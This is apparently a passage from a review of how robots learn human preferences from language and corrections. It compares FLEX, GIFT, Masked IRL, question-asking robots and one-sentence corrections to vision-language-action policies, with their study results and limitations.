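ALGAE has to guess from a movement what the person cared about, although the person could often just say it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method called FLEX that takes features from sentences and weights from demonstrations. Let F be the robot's current set of features, F* the set the person has in mind, and ℓ the sentence. By Bayes' rule,

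P(F* | F, ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | F*, F) × P(F* | F).

The weights don't appear because the model assumes that what people say depends only on which features they and the robot are using. "Don't spill on my laptop" is then evidence that the laptop belongs on FLEX's list of features, but not of how much it should count. If the laptop is already on the list, the robot learns nothing from "stay even further away from the laptop." QuickLAP, by contrast, also uses what people say to estimate how much a weight should change.

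FLEX doesn't calculate these probabilities. It treats all feature sets as equally probable beforehand and has a language model propose one that explains the sentence, using three kinds of edit in a fixed order:

- Add. If the list doesn't cover what the person said, the language model names a new feature and writes code for it. After "Don't spill on my laptop", it adds distance from the laptop.
- Generalise. The language model infers the purpose behind the sentence and widens existing features to match. After "Don't spill on my phone too", the laptop feature becomes one for all electronic devices.
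- Mask. The language model checks each feature separately and removes those that no longer matter. After "Wait, ignore the bowl now", it removes distance from the bowl.

This could help a person who tells the coffee arm to keep away from them, because FLEX could add the feature that QuickLAP lacked.

FLEX checks for a missing feature only after the person complains, and it does so by comparing the complaint with the names of the features. If the list includes a feature called "laptop avoidance", the language model will probably classify the list as sufficient, even if the code behind that name measures the wrong thing. A β estimated from a push depends on what the feature actually measures, so it could catch some faults that a check of names would miss.

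In the study's main example, a simulated user discovers two errors from the robot arm's behaviour after the scene has changed. The user first sees a bowl on the table, mistakenly thinks it matters, and tells the robot to go near it. FLEX adds the feature, which does no visible harm until the bowl and the laptop are close together and the arm carries the coffee towards the laptop to get near the bowl. The user then tells the robot to ignore the bowl, and FLEX removes the feature. Later, a phone lies right by the laptop. The arm avoids both, but only because it is avoiding the laptop, so the user sees nothing to correct. The missing phone feature becomes apparent only when someone takes the laptop away and the arm no longer avoids the phone.

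The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in a grid world where a robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous ground. One was ALGAE, which only adds features. Another started with a long list and only removed features. The third asked the language model for a new list in a single request. The scores again run from 0 to 1:

| Edits needed | ALGAE | Only removes | Single request | FLEX |
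|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed these cases to need particular edits, so methods limited to one kind of edit were bound to struggle with some of them. The single request is a fairer comparison because it allowed any change to the list. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, which suggests that splitting the job into separate questions makes the language model more reliable.

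The language model still made the wrong decision or wrote the wrong feature in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of maskings, with 105 trials of each. If these errors were independent, about 17% of sentences would lead to at least one wrong edit, and about 61% of five-sentence sequences would contain one. That probably overstates the damage, since masking can remove a feature that FLEX added by mistake. The experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably make fewer errors.

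Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm, five in a row with each of three methods. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and for avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They did not find FLEX significantly easier to use. When the researchers combined the participants' sentences with an expert's demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. But participants watched the correct movement next to the robot's own before typing, so the study didn't test whether people notice a missing feature without that help.

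A stronger language model would still make some errors, because some preferences are personal. Suppose someone asks the arm to keep coffee away from an old radio but doesn't say that it belonged to their grandmother. Without the real reason, the language model uses the most common one, so FLEX might infer that the person wants to protect electronics, and the arm would start making detours around the phone.

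*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) generalises in a similar way without changing the reward. From demonstrations of keeping coffee away from a laptop, a language model might infer that the person wants to keep liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. When a new object appears, the language model either matches it to an object from training or labels it a distractor, and the robot applies its old reward to the result. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their names. But the language model has only these two options, so if an object matters for a reason that the demonstrations didn't reveal, GIFT will label it a distractor, and nothing will prompt the robot to ask about it.

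### Deciding what to ignore

A robot that learns its reward directly from the raw state, as in deep inverse reinforcement learning, doesn't need a list of features, but many different rewards can explain a few demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to rule out some of them. Its state has 19 numbers for the position and angle of the robot's hand and the positions of the person, laptop and table. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of these numbers matter.

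The simplest way to use the marks would be to set all the other numbers to zero. If the language model then wrongly excluded the person's position, the reward could never depend on it. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

Here r is the learned reward, s is the state, and mⱼ is 1 if the language model marked number j as relevant. The penalty grows when changing a supposedly irrelevant number changes the reward. If the demonstrations depend strongly on the person's position, the network can still use it, but the penalty will be higher. With the language model's imperfect marks, this penalty worked better than setting numbers to zero. A method that used language without any marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform equally well.

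People often leave out part of an instruction. If someone says only "stay away", the language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path and suggests possible meanings. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. It offered 1.12 suggestions on average, so it usually gave only one.

| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that it marked |
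|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying an instruction removed many irrelevant numbers, but also a few more that were relevant. That could be a bad trade for the coffee arm, because keeping an irrelevant number only slows learning, while removing a relevant one may leave the arm without the person's position.

The approach doesn't need a feature for distance from the chest, because the network can compute that distance from the positions of the hand and the person. But it doesn't detect when the state is missing information, such as whether the cup is open.

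### Asking about features that vary

FLEX waits for the person to complain. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* instead checks the person's demonstrations for known features that vary so widely that the person may have neglected them.

To decide what counts as wide variation, the researchers simulated people who attended to different combinations of features. They recorded how much each feature varied when the simulated person attended to it and when they ignored it, and fitted a curve to each case. For a set U of possibly neglected features, the robot calculates

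P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × Π P(variance of feature i | neglected or attended),

where each feature counts as neglected if it is in U and attended otherwise. For example, if the observed variation in distance from the laptop is four times as common among people who ignore the laptop, and both cases start out equally probable, the robot assigns an 80% probability to neglect.

Four features can form 16 such sets and eight can form 256, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. It is prompted to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect clear problems from ignoring it, and to drop doubtful cases. This saves the person from questions about the fork, but it also removes unusual preferences before the robot has looked at the demonstrations.

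In simulation, the robot began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and could then ask for up to five more. Its targeted requests worked nearly as well as requests based on the right answer. They remained useful when the researchers added four irrelevant objects: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Neglecting height did little harm, probably because people who attended to the other three features often kept the cup low anyway.

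Naming a feature improved learning in the study with 12 people and a real arm, but the experimenters chose the feature and always chose the right one. The study therefore did not test whether the robot could find the problem itself. When the researchers applied the same learning rule to every kind of request, the differences between the requests were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Naming the feature did not reduce participants' reported workload (p = 0.48). Five people preferred the request that named the feature, five preferred to watch the robot's attempt first, and two preferred a request without any explanation.

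Some participants also misunderstood the request. When the robot was uncertain about distance from the laptop, some moved closer to it to show a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as they could. The two groups' demonstrations taught the robot opposite things. Participants also controlled the other features less carefully, as they were told they could.

Asking about a feature that doesn't matter can mislead the robot. Suppose it asks about the bowl, and the person demonstrates a path around it just to be polite. The learning rule assumes that the person was paying attention to the bowl, so it treats the detour as strong evidence that the bowl matters. The paper suggests that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters, but the tested procedure doesn't include that step.

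### Training the movement directly

Many robots now have no explicit objective to correct. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next movements. Engineers train it on recordings of people controlling a robot. If a person takes over during a task, engineers can add that person's actions to the training data, and the robot learns to copy them without inferring the reason for them.

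At its best, this approach removes the designer's list of features, which is the main source of the problem. Anything the cameras can see may influence the movement, including things that nobody could name or trace. A person who is uneasy about the arm but can't explain why can take over and move it differently. The approach also suits tasks such as folding a shirt, for which engineers would struggle to write an objective.

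*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) reports results for π0.5, a policy of this kind that engineers had trained further for a particular workspace. There it scored 95.0% on picking up and placing objects and 92.5% on folding a shirt. After the researchers moved the robot's base, it succeeded in only 10 of 30 attempts in each of two conditions with a familiar object, in 2 of 30 with a new object, and never at folding the shirt. Its training data consisted of demonstrations, but training would use interventions in much the same way, as actions to copy. Kwon and colleagues point out that repairing a policy through further training takes new data and a new deployment each time the setting changes.

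The test for unexplained feedback doesn't carry over to such a policy, because there are no candidate objectives to assess with β. Engineers could calculate how improbable the person's action was under the policy, but almost every useful correction would be improbable, because people step in when the robot is about to do something else. Training then makes the new action more probable whatever the reason for it, so the policy learns to imitate both a push to protect someone's chest and an accidental bump.

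The robot can still lack what it needs to represent the person's wishes. If the cameras can't show whether the cup is open, a person's interventions with open and closed cups will seem to contradict each other. The network may average them or learn to tell them apart by a coincidence, such as the lighting on the day. Engineers might notice errors that further training doesn't remove, but a large network can memorise enough individual examples to hide those errors.

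### What one sentence can repair

Kwon and colleagues also asked which failures a person can correct without retraining the policy. They ran π0.5 and another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on. One person then labelled the failures, counting each instruction once for each policy that failed at it:

| What went wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
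| Misunderstood the instruction | 47% | 50% | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row |
| Picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% | Takes a can instead of the milk |
| Moved too far or too little, or with the wrong force | 23% | 22% | Reaches the right object but grasps too high |
| Gave up after the first step | 5% | 7% | Never starts the second part of the task |

The correction method suits only errors of distance or force. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a rough size and a time window. The robot then adds a small push with that direction and size to the policy's actions, only during that window.

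On the real robot, a one-sentence correction raised the number of successes from 10 to 30 out of 30 in both conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 with the new object. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts. Success at folding shirts and stacking boxes stayed at zero. In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. Some of those attempts might have succeeded on a second try without a correction, but the study did not test this.

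When the researchers applied one fixed correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it rescued five of the nine failures but ruined eight of the 41 successes. The researchers wrote the correction sentences themselves, so it isn't clear how well other people would judge the size and timing of a correction. A language model that watched the same videos and wrote corrections in the same form recovered none of the failures, even with up to ten tries.

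Kwon and colleagues describe the limits of their method as hypothesis space misspecification. A small push can mean "lower" but not "the other bowl", so no number of pushes will redirect a policy that has chosen the wrong object. In their study, a person diagnosed the kind of failure before anyone wrote a correction, which is what β was meant to do for the coffee arm.

The policy also learns nothing from the sentence. If someone told the coffee arm to move left between the second and third seconds, the cup would clear their chest as long as they stayed in the same seat. If they changed seats, the arm would still move left at the same moment.
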